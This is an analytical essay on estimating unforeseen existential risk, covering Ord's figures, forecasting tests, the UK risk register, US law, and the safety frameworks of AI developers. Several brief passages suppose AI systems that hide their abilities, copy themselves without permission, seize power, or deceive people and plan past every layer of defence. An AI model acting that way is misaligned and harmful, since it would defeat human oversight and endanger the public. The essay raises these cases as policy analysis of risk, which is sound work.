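The usual reply is that evidence exists about the class, even if there is none about its members. People keep recognising new dangers, and most of the serious ones come from new technology. That is true, but a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century illustrates how much depends on the choice of class. If something has not happened in *n* trials, and we know nothing else about it, the rule gives this chance that it will happen at least once in the next *m* trials:

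*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

If the trials are humanity's 2,000 centuries, the chance of extinction in the next century is 1 in 2,002, or about 0.05%. If they are the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, the chance over the next 100 years is 100 ÷ 182, or 55%. Both records are accurate, and both 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000 fall between the two results. Evidence about the class is enough to reject zero, but it does not favour Ord's 1 in 30 over 1 in 1,000.

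The philosopher David Thorstad also wants better evidence, but for different claims. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that he does not think existential risk is very high and that the most speculative ideas about the long-term future lack evidence. One of his examples is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that if humanity survives the present period, risk will fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low. Ord used a milder version of this idea to explain why his figure for unforeseen risks is not higher. He said that people may start handling the risks better within the century. Someone who rejects the idea for lack of evidence therefore loses a reason to keep the figure down, so demanding better evidence does not necessarily lower the estimate.

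Declining to give a number doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Leaving unforeseen risk out of a total counts it as zero, and decisions still imply some weight for it. Suppose a government pays $1 billion for a programme that lowers the existential risk from pandemics by 0.01 percentage points, but refuses to pay the same for one that would remove a hundredth of all unforeseen risk. If it cares only about reducing risk, it is acting as though unforeseen risk were below 1%.

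But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state must be able to justify its policies to the people they burden, and should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister might think unforeseen risk is 5% and still refuse the programme because voters would find the reasons too speculative. Decisions therefore show that people cannot stay entirely neutral about unforeseen risks, but we cannot infer a particular probability from them.

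### Estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed ten ways of estimating existential risk and found that researchers using the same method can reach very different answers. Two groups estimated the chance that influenza experiments would start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

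Narayanan and Kapoor point to the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures so low that they look like zero on the published graph. The thirtyfold gap between Ord's and Global Challenges' estimates of unforeseen risk is modest by comparison, though a larger group of assessors would probably have disagreed more.

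Ord has a partial answer. He told Wiblin and colleagues that an estimate of 2% for the risk from AI would not be very different from his own 10%, because a little evidence could shift anyone's estimate by a factor of five on such an uncertain question, and people should do much the same things in either case. This seems fair for a factor of five but less convincing for a factor of 30, which could easily change what is worth paying for.

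Disagreement can also push an estimate upwards. An assessor who gives equal weight to 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000 should act on their average, about 1.7%. With 90% of the weight on the lower figure, the average is still 0.42%, or about 1 in 240. To get below 1 in 500, the assessor would have to be about 97% sure that the lower figure is right.

This is probably the best argument for staying well above 1 in 1,000, but it works only if 1 in 30 deserves a few per cent of the weight. If every published estimate got that much weight, anyone could raise everybody's estimate by publishing a large number. If someone announced that unforeseen risk was 1 in 2, a reader who gave that claim 5% of the weight would have to add about 2.5 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk run high because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the field. The same may be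 true of unforeseen risk, since both published assessments of it came from people who had chosen to work on existential risk.

Better methods might narrow the gap. Beard and colleagues complain that the Global Challenges report had no transparent method for setting its probabilities, and suggest using the Delphi technique for any update. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. Those with extreme answers have to defend them. The procedure would at least show why two people disagree about unforeseen risk, but a group can converge on the wrong answer, particularly if its members share a bias.

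Interviewers can also improve individual answers. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim questioned specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. Many at first disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them imagine what properties such a disease would need. After that, all but one gave useful answers, which agreed reasonably well. But the method worked because the experts had a disease to imagine, so it can't be used for a danger that nobody has described.

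### Koehler's "explosion of concern"

In the 2020 interview, Ord rejected the idea of starting from a sceptical position. He thought people should take a realistic stance on everything, and that a deliberately sceptical one was useful only for solving a social problem, such as scientists announcing too many false discoveries. Arden Koehler replied that something else must then "constrain the explosion of concern", and objected that Ord's reasoning would make the dangers nobody has thought of the most worrying of all.

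Ord pointed to his specific arguments about AI, but he also told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists face a similar puzzle. Exponentially many sentences might describe something about the world, and scientists somehow pick out a few as worth testing. How they do this is an unsolved problem in the philosophy of science. Ord suspected that people single out certain dangers in the same way.

No particular danger invented on the spot deserves much worry, because the probabilities of separate catastrophes have to fit within a fixed total. If unforeseen risk is 1 in 30 and a million different unforeseen catastrophes are conceivable, their average probability is at most 1 in 30 million. Inventing a million more would halve the average without changing the total.

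That removes the explosion but doesn't determine how large the total should be. Koehler herself suggested that people can do nothing about dangers they have no idea of. If she is right, that would be a reason to spend less on them, but it would not make them less likely.

### Can anything prove a figure wrong?

Beard and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's remark that theories about the end of the world "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". If an unforeseen catastrophe destroys humanity, nobody will be left to check Ord's estimate. If no such catastrophe happens by 2120, his estimate will still look reasonable, because he gave that outcome a 29 in 30 chance.

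Surviving a century counts slightly against Ord's estimate. His estimate implies a 96.7% chance of a safe century, and an estimate of 1 in 1,000 implies a 99.9% chance, so a safe century is about 1.03 times as likely on the lower estimate. If both risks stayed constant, it would take about 91 safe centuries for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

Checking a forecaster's track record is also difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never gives a figure below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Being 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better would require comparing about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude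 that a systematic overestimate of rare events is impossible to detect.

That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters give the same answer on 99% of the questions. A test could be limited to rare events. Suppose there are 1,000 independent questions on which one forecaster says 1% and the other says 0.1%. The first expects about ten of the events to happen and the second expects one. Choosing the lower forecaster if three or fewer happen, and the higher one otherwise, would be wrong only 1 or 2% of the time.

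But a forecaster who passed would have shown skill at estimating the chance of events such as record rainfall or a sudden resignation, and that skill may not carry over to unforeseen existential risks. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would not believe a successful election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land, because the two subjects are too different. Longer time horizons add to the doubt, since Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly when they had to look more than 12 months ahead.

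Betting also has a flaw, since nobody can collect after an extinction. Metaculus asks people to forecast extinction in good faith. Beard and colleagues mention a proposal to have people trade something that would be useful in a catastrophe, such as places in a survival shelter. Prices might indicate how worried people were about nuclear war, but they would be less informative about unforeseen risks, because buyers could not know whether the shelter would protect them.

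### Partial tests

Some tests could still catch a bad estimate, or at least a bad way of making one.

One way to test the estimates is to take a dated list of existential risks, collect the dangers that specialists came to take seriously afterwards, and count how many were missing from it. Ord's table names five risks from human activity: AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. All five had some counterpart on Bostrom's 2002 list. That is a much better record than the imaginary list of 1930 would have had, and it gives some reason to think that specialists' lists now miss less.

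Five lines is a very small sample, though. If each had a 1 in 4 chance of being missing from the 2002 list, there would still have been a 24% chance that all five appeared on it. Ord and Bostrom were also colleagues at Oxford, so the later table is hardly an independent check on the earlier list. In a fairer test, outsiders would choose the new dangers. Even that would measure how often lists miss something, not how often the missing dangers end civilisation.

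Another test would be to score the probabilities forecasters give to "other" on short-run questions, such as which party will win an election or what caused a plane crash. If they gave "other" an average of 10% on 400 such questions, it should be the right answer about 40 times. If it were right 70 times, they would clearly be giving it too little probability, and if it were right 15 times, too much. This would help to settle whether the neglect of "other" in the car experiment or the drift towards equal shares is the bigger problem among practised forecasters. It would not reveal the right figure for existential risk, because someone writing an election question can try to list every likely winner, but nobody can do the same for catastrophes.

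A consistency test is easier to run. The same person estimates the total risk, each named risk and the risk from everything else, preferably on different days and in a different order. If they put the total at 5%, the named risks at 4% combined and everything else at 3%, at least one answer has to change, unless the risks overlap heavily. Repeating the questions later would show whether the answers are stable. Beard and colleagues cite a study that asked experts about sea-level rise twice, two years apart, without letting them consult their first answers. They warn that a changed answer may mean the expert was guessing or had learned something. Both tests can expose carelessness, but two people who consistently gave very different estimates, such as 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000, would both pass.

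Smaller disasters provide a more direct test. Some readers of Ord's book have objected that if unforeseen risks had a 3% chance of causing extinction, the world should see smaller disasters, killing perhaps 10% of people, much more often. No such disaster has happened since 1945. The strength of this evidence depends on how many smaller disasters we should expect for each existential catastrophe. The table assumes that the risk has been constant since 1945.

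| Lesser disasters expected for each existential catastrophe | Chance of none in 81 years if unforeseen risk is 1 in 30 per century | Chance of none if it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 99% |
| 100 | 7% | 92% |

The lack of disasters is only weak evidence for the lower figure if the ratio is 10, but fairly strong evidence if it is 100. Nobody knows the ratio, and some dangers may have no lesser version. Ord also expects much of the risk to come from technologies that do not exist yet, which could not have caused disasters in the past century. So the test counts against the view that unforeseen risk has been at 1 in 30 since 1945, but Ord does not have to hold that view.

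Near misses would add to this evidence. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid size with a 0.4% chance of striking the Earth each year. A 100-year record would most likely contain no strikes, and counting only strikes would then underestimate the risk. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would give a better estimate. Near misses from unforeseen dangers would include cases like the damage to the ozone layer, where a slightly different choice of chemicals could have been much worse. How close each case came to disaster would be a matter of judgement.

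### False authority

Some people who accept these estimates as honest guesses still object to publishing them as numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom from AI at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

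*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures are not completely objective and are meant to show only the right order of magnitude, but adds that readers could still anchor on them too strongly. The WLF reviewer complains that journalists repeated Ord's total of 1 in 6 as though it were a real statement about the world. The estimate for unforeseen risks, which has the least support of all, is easy to overlook within that total.

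Incentives make the problem worse, because assessors who admit uncertainty risk looking less credible, and those who set out their reasoning make it easier for others to find mistakes. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's subjective opinion. They rate individual opinion as very poor at handling uncertainty, but note that the public and policymakers often receive it well, especially when it comes from someone famous.

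These are good reasons to publish the reasoning and a margin of error with every figure. They are weaker reasons for using words instead, since Khan's remark shows how differently people use even "optimist". People can at least challenge a specific number if it turns out to be baseless. The objection also isn't evidence about the size of the risk, since 1 in 1,000 looks just as authoritative as 1 in 30.

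### Ranges and blank entries

An assessor who doubts that any single number is justified can give a range, such as 0.1% to 3.3%. This is more honest, but it may not settle a decision, because people who accept the same range can still disagree about how to use it. Suppose a government can either remove 0.2 percentage points of pandemic risk or, for the same money, remove a tenth of all unforeseen risk. The second option removes 0.33 points at the top of the range and 0.01 at the bottom. A minister who plans for the highest estimate should choose the second option, while one who wants the largest guaranteed reduction should choose the first. A minister who gives the two ends equal weight should also choose the first, since the average benefit of the second is 0.17 points.

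Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right, because approving only policies that are worthwhile at negligible risk would rule out every expensive precaution, which amounts to deciding as if the lowest estimate were correct.

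Some methods allow an assessor to leave part of the probability uncommitted. In an example from Beard and colleagues, an assessor judges that human adaptability supports a 30% probability that humanity survives the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that it does not. The other 60% stays uncommitted because the evidence does not settle it. The assessor then combines the results for different pieces of evidence. For unforeseen risks, nearly all of the probability might stay uncommitted. That would reflect the evidence accurately, but it would be of little use to anyone setting a budget.

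A full distribution keeps more information than a range. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but prefers to show the whole spread of values because "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Ord also thinks of his AI estimate as the average of a broad distribution. For a single choice between two programmes, the average is often all that matters. The spread matters more when deciding whether to pay for research, since research is most valuable when it could change the estimate a lot. However, assessors who use a distribution have to justify all of it, even when they cannot justify a single number.

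Beard and colleagues favour the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence in the finding. An assessor could write "about 1 in 30, very low confidence" beside unforeseen risks and "one in a million, high confidence" beside asteroids. Ord's uniform factor of three hides this difference. But confidence labels cannot be added together, so people tend to drop them when calculating a total.

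The most cautious choice is to write "not estimated". The total in Ord's table would then read "at least 15%" instead of 1 in 6. Leslie and Bostrom also listed the unforeseen without a figure. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) partly supports this approach. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* introduces his reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox by noting that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so their probabilities cannot be calculated from past events. Baum argues that better estimates generally take more work and that decisions only sometimes need a probability. In their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accept the trade-off but think researchers could easily make their methods both more rigorous and easier to use.

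A government can leave the entry for unforeseen risks blank if it only wants to know whether total risk is high enough to justify a department. But a blank entry doesn't help it divide that department's budget between pandemics and unforeseen risks, and in practice risks left blank often get the same funding as risks estimated at zero.

### Unawareness

Philosophers have a more basic worry about all these methods. Ordinary probability theory starts from a list of possibilities and spreads belief over it, but someone who is unaware of a possibility has not given it any probability, even a low one. A residual category is an attempt to repair the list by adding "something I have not thought of", but it may not be possible to treat that entry like the others.

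Reverse Bayesianism is the proposal that when people become aware of a new possibility, they should keep the ratios between their old probabilities the same. If someone thought pandemics were twice as likely as nuclear war to end civilisation, hearing about mirror bacteria should not change that ratio. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this cannot be a general rule, because becoming aware of something can also be evidence. Someone who learns about mirror bacteria might reasonably conclude that biology is more dangerous than they thought, and so raise their probability for pandemics relative to nuclear war.

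The residual entry raises the same difficulty. Suppose an assessor sets it at 3%, then adds a separate entry for mirror bacteria at 1%. The residual entry should fall to 2% if the assessor had already allowed for surprises of this kind. It might stay at 3%, or even rise, if the surprise suggests that the list was worse than the assessor believed. An assessor can make the figure at least partly testable by saying in advance which discoveries would change it, and in which direction. Ord gave no such rule for his estimate of 1 in 30.

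Joe Roussos and Anthony DiGiovanni have raised this problem for people who try to improve the far future. DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that people are unaware of so many possible consequences of their actions that they often cannot say whether an action makes the world better or worse overall. On this view, assessors don't know all the effects of a precaution, in addition to not knowing the size of unforeseen risk. Surveillance meant to catch an unknown danger might help a future dictator, and it may have other effects, good or bad, that nobody has imagined. The argument is a good reason not to treat every precaution as a gain. But it has a severe drawback, because an assessor who accepts it in full may be unable to rank policies by their long-run effects, even when the policies address dangers that everyone can name.

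## How do governments and AI developers prepare for dangers that are not on their lists?

Governments pay for some protection against dangers they have not identified, though they rarely give those dangers a probability. They typically list the emergencies they can describe, work out what these would have in common, and prepare for that. The leading AI developers also keep lists of dangers, and some have promised to look for dangers that are not on them.

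### How the UK draws up its list

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The newest edition, published in July 2026, has 95 entries, including floods, power cuts, terrorist attacks and pandemics, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), from the UK Government.

Departments look for dangers in their own fields and write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, meaning the worst plausible version after they exclude the most unlikely ones. They then score it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens within five years, or within two for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. Impact includes deaths, economic damage, disruption to essential services and other harms. The table shows the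 scales for likelihood and deaths in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

The scale for deaths rises about fivefold at each step and stops at 5. If it continued at the same rate, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11. Instead, it would score 5, the same as an accident that killed 1,100 people. The scale is good enough for officials who plan for floods and power cuts, but it cannot distinguish a national disaster from human extinction.

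Officials also keep many dangers off the list. An older guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has made public, generally required evidence that an event had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. Officials could also leave out a danger if its effects resembled those of a more likely danger, its description was too specific to assess, or there was too little evidence to assess it.

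Ord's estimate of unforeseen existential risk, 1 in 30 per century, is about 1 in 3,000 per year if spread evenly, which would easily meet the first requirement. The Global Challenges figure of 0.1% per century is 1 in 100,000 per year, exactly on the threshold. But an unforeseen danger would fail the requirement for evidence on either estimate, and no department could write a worst-case scenario for it. Even if officials did make an entry, the chance over five years would be about 0.17% on Ord's estimate, which would get the lowest likelihood score.

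The register also leaves out slow-moving dangers. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of these separately. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the July edition still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. That label suits gradual disempowerment, but not an AI system that seized power in a week, which would be an emergency.

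Officials added several of the newest entries after recent incidents. These include a failure of digital systems, added after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and a cyberattack on water supplies, added after reports of such attacks. Learning from events is sensible, but it works only for dangers that are preceded by events people can survive.

Officials can also miss dangers that specialists know well. In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash over Europe, and authorities closed 300 airports in 12 countries. Neither the 2008 register nor the one published a month before the eruption had mentioned volcanoes. John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee that nobody had thought about any risk from Icelandic volcanoes, although they erupt often. The committee's report, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks*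 (2021), attributes part of the disruption to an excessive response that resulted from this lack of preparation. In this report's terms, the volcano was an unlisted risk rather than an unforeseen one, since any geologist could have described it.

### What went wrong with Covid-19

Pandemics, by contrast, had been near the top of the British list for a decade. The 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for other new infectious diseases, and gave both a likelihood score of 4. It estimated 20,000 to 750,000 deaths from influenza and up to 100 from a new disease, such as a coronavirus. By November 2021, according to the House of Lords report, Covid-19 had killed 166,730 people in the UK.

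The number of deaths was well within what planners had imagined, but they had imagined deaths from influenza. They assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for anything else that spread through the air. They based the 2011 influenza strategy on the assumption that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading once it had arrived, so it was little help to ministers deciding about mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine.

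Officials had some warning. In 2016 they held an exercise about an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, and identified questions about quarantine, protective equipment and testing in the community. An influenza exercise that year led to the conclusion that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. Karen Reddin, who took part in it, told the Lords committee that there was a "lack of will" to act on the lessons while Brexit occupied the government.

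The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's statement* (2024) says, "The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic." It also describes weaknesses unrelated to which disease the UK had prepared for. Many people were already in poor health, and hospitals and care services were close to capacity in normal times. Both would have made almost any large emergency worse, including one nobody had foreseen.

The register now covers "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. Officials give it the highest impact score and a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years. It is the closest thing in the register to an entry for unlisted dangers. A government can estimate the probability of a danger it cannot identify if similar dangers have occurred before, but nobody could do this for an unknown technology, which has no such record. The world has had five influenza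 or coronavirus pandemics since 1918. If pandemics struck at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any five years would be about 20%, although not all five were catastrophic.

Even the disease X scenario is partly based on influenza. It assumes that up to half the population falls ill, as the 2017 influenza entry did, though the UK Government guide warns that the true figure could be higher or lower.

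### Planning for consequences

The Lords committee thought the country should rely less on predicting particular emergencies and more on "generalised resilience", the ability to cope with whatever happens. It objected to the two-year horizon that the assessment then used for every risk. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". The committee asked for a five-year horizon, a separate 15-year assessment of slow and unlikely dangers, several scenarios for risks that could unfold in different ways, and an independent office to check whether departments were ready.

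In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the Cabinet Office accepted the extra scenarios where they would be useful. It extended the horizon to up to five years for some risks, but not to 15, and put off a decision on the independent office. It also defended the existing approach, in which planners look for effects that the listed risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, and build capabilities to deal with them. It claimed that this gives "some degree of preparedness against unforeseen risks".

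General plans can work against unlisted dangers because different dangers can have the same effects. A hospital generator works whether a storm, a hacker or something unheard of has cut the power. But planners work out the shared effects, and how large they might be, from the risks already on the list. If no listed risk involves several years without a harvest, the general plans will not provide for that, and the country will be unprepared for a new danger that ruins harvests. A longer list helps even if every item on it is wrong, because each new scenario may add an effect that the others lack.

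### The American law and RAND's six hazards

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The department has to give Congress expert estimates of the cumulative risk, separate estimates for the most worrying threats where feasible, and a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones. It also has to explain what limits its ability to assess them.

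The Act requires a total and its main parts, but not a residual entry. A reader could try to subtract the parts from the total, but would face the same problems as with the forecasting tournament.

Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, carried out an assessment for the department in 2024. Their *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers only asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. They concluded that the risk from the last four had risen recently or would rise over the next decade, while the two natural hazards showed no such trend. Human activity is behind most of that rise and could also be creating dangers outside these six, but the assessment has no category for reporting them to Congress.

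Another part of the Act, which depends less on the list, requires the government to plan how it would meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Supplying survivors with food and water would help after many disasters that RAND did not assess.

### What AI developers have promised

OpenAI made the clearest promise to look for unlisted dangers. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk from its models: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said this list was almost certainly incomplete and, in a separate section, promised to search continually for unknown categories of catastrophic risk.

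OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally had a section on unknown risks. The second version, from April 2025, replaced it with a general process for assessing risks and five tests for deciding which ones to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories passed: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put several others on a second list for further research, including models that hide their abilities and models that copy themselves without permission.

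The tests give OpenAI a reasoned way to add a danger once somebody has described it, which the first version lacked. They are less useful for unforeseen dangers. Nobody can measure an ability that nobody has thought to test for, so the requirement that a harm be measurable excludes such dangers, much as the British rule about insufficient evidence does.

Other developers have differed on whether to include persuasive AI among the dangers they track. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. In a footnote to its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it did not yet understand the danger of persuasive AI well enough to make commitments about it.

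The European Union tries to make developers look for risks beyond a fixed list. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess for their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also draw up a wider list of risks that a model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must consider what is known about the model and past incidents, then decide which of these risks are serious and widespread enough to count as systemic.

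The Code also calls for open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model for unexpected behaviour instead of checking for a particular ability. This seems the most promising provision for unforeseen dangers, because a tester can notice something strange without having predicted it. But a tester sees only what one model does during the test, and gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system passed.

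Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to. California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, is narrower because it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, which excludes unforeseen risks. This is understandable in a law that can lead to fines, since a court could hardly punish a company for missing a risk that nobody could have predicted. None of these documents, European or American, gives a probability for dangers outside its list.

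### Measures that need no named danger

Some precautions do not depend on a list at all, although each would be useless against certain kinds of catastrophe.

Horizon scanning is the search for early signs of new dangers. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on the academy's review of the British risk assessment, recommends "red teaming" (asking people to attack a plan) and "grim storytelling" to bring out possibilities that officials might otherwise miss. The BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, written for people who keep organisations running in a crisis, suggests a more modest everyday practice of following risk registers, news, government publications and industry reports. This practice finds only dangers that somebody has already written about, so it is best at catching risks that are known but unlisted. Diligent scanning might have turned up the 1992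 letter about mirror life, for instance, but it could not have revealed ozone loss before chemists worked out what CFCs do. Funding for atmospheric chemistry might have brought that discovery forward.

Scanning also achieves nothing if nobody acts on the results, as the exercises of 2016 showed.

Planning alternative food sources is a more concrete precaution. An asteroid, a supervolcano or a nuclear war could fill the upper atmosphere with dust or smoke and ruin harvests for years. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood and bacteria grown on natural gas. The same foods would help if something unknown dimmed the sun. They might also help if a new disease killed the major crops, provided that factories kept running. They would not protect people from a disease that killed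 them directly or from a permanent tyranny.

Communications need a similar backup. The Lords committee warned that severe space weather could disable satellite navigation, the internet and power supplies for weeks or longer. Radios with their own power would let governments coordinate and tell people where to find food or how to avoid infection. However, nobody may know what to tell people in the first days of an unprecedented catastrophe. A backup network might also do harm if a hostile AI used it to deceive people.

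Reserves can be goods, spare capacity or money. Goods are the least flexible, because somebody has to guess in advance what people will need. Britain's national stock of protective equipment, which officials had assembled for influenza, contained no gowns when Covid-19 arrived. Spare hospital beds and trained staff are more flexible. Money is the most flexible, and Dickens has suggested that people worried about unforeseen risks could invest it in a fund and spend it once the danger is clearer. But a fund cannot buy gowns when every country wants them at once, and it is useless if a catastrophe happens too fast for anyone to spend the money.

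Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg combine such measures in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They distinguish three layers of protection. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Extinction happens only if all three fail, so

risk of extinction = P(prevention fails) × P(response fails, given that) × P(resilience fails, given both)

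Cotton-Barratt and colleagues generally favour putting substantial effort into three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, containing it and surviving it. If, to use invented numbers, the layers had a 20%, 25% and 10% chance of failing, each given that the earlier ones had failed, the overall risk would be 0.5%. Halving any one of these probabilities would halve that risk. The later layers matter for unforeseen dangers because people often cannot prevent what they have not imagined, but may still be able to contain or survive it.

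The layers can fail together, though. Unlike a flood, a terrorist or a hostile AI might plan to get past all of them. The last probability in the formula could then be close to 100%, and adding more shelters would barely reduce it. The formula also covers only extinction. The survivors of a disaster may be too few, or too badly governed, to rebuild, and a dystopia may arise without a disaster that response teams would recognise.

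### Should people prepare broadly or work on known risks?

Dickens argued that if unforeseen risks are larger than the known ones, people should put more effort into making civilisation robust and less into reducing particular dangers. He added that this might not change much, because people have a better idea of how to reduce known risks and the world already neglects those badly.

Aird drew a similar lesson from Ord's table. In 2020 the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommended seven problems to work on, three of them broad: global priorities research, building the effective altruism movement, and improving how institutions make decisions. Since Ord rates unforeseen and "other" risks far above nuclear war and climate change, Aird suggested that some people and donations might move towards the broad work. He added that Ord's figures measure only the size of each risk, not how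 easy it is to reduce.

Neglect is not a clear reason to prioritise either unforeseen or known risks. Hardly anyone works on unforeseen risks as such, so they are even more neglected than engineered pandemics. But neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if there is something useful to do, and useful work is easier to identify for pandemics, where a biologist can start on air filters or vaccines now.

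A high estimate of unforeseen risk can also make work on known dangers look less valuable. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng showed in 2016 that, on certain assumptions, a higher probability of extinction reduces how much people should be willing to spend on lowering it. A higher risk also shortens the future that this work would protect. If unforeseen risk were the only risk remaining after this century and never changed, humanity would last another 30 centuries on average at a risk of 1 in 30 per century, and another 1,000 centuries at 1 in 1,000. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic today would secure more than thirty times as much future at the lower risk. Few people expect the risk to stay constant forever, but anyone who expects it to stay high for a long time has a reason to prefer measures that lower it permanently, such as better institutions.

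How much the size of unforeseen risk matters depends on which other risks a broad programme would reduce. Suppose a donor can fund either a programme that cuts the risk from engineered pandemics by one-fiftieth or, for the same money, a broad programme that cuts every risk it affects by one two-hundredth. On Ord's figures, the pandemic programme would remove 0.067 percentage points of existential risk. The table shows how many percentage points the broad programme would remove, using Ord's figures for all the named risks and his "other" line, and treating the risks as additive.

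| Probability of unforeseen catastrophe | Broad programme also works against AI | It does not work against AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 (Ord) | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 1 in 1,000 (Global Challenges) | 0.079 | 0.029 |

The broad programme does better than the pandemic programme in the first column and worse in the second, whichever estimate of unforeseen risk the donor accepts. With these invented rates of success, whether the programme would help against AI matters more than a thirtyfold disagreement about unforeseen risk, because AI makes up more than half of Ord's total. Food stores would do little to stop a superintelligence from taking control. Better government decisions might help a good deal, but it is much harder to tell whether a grant has improved those decisions than whether it has added to food stores.
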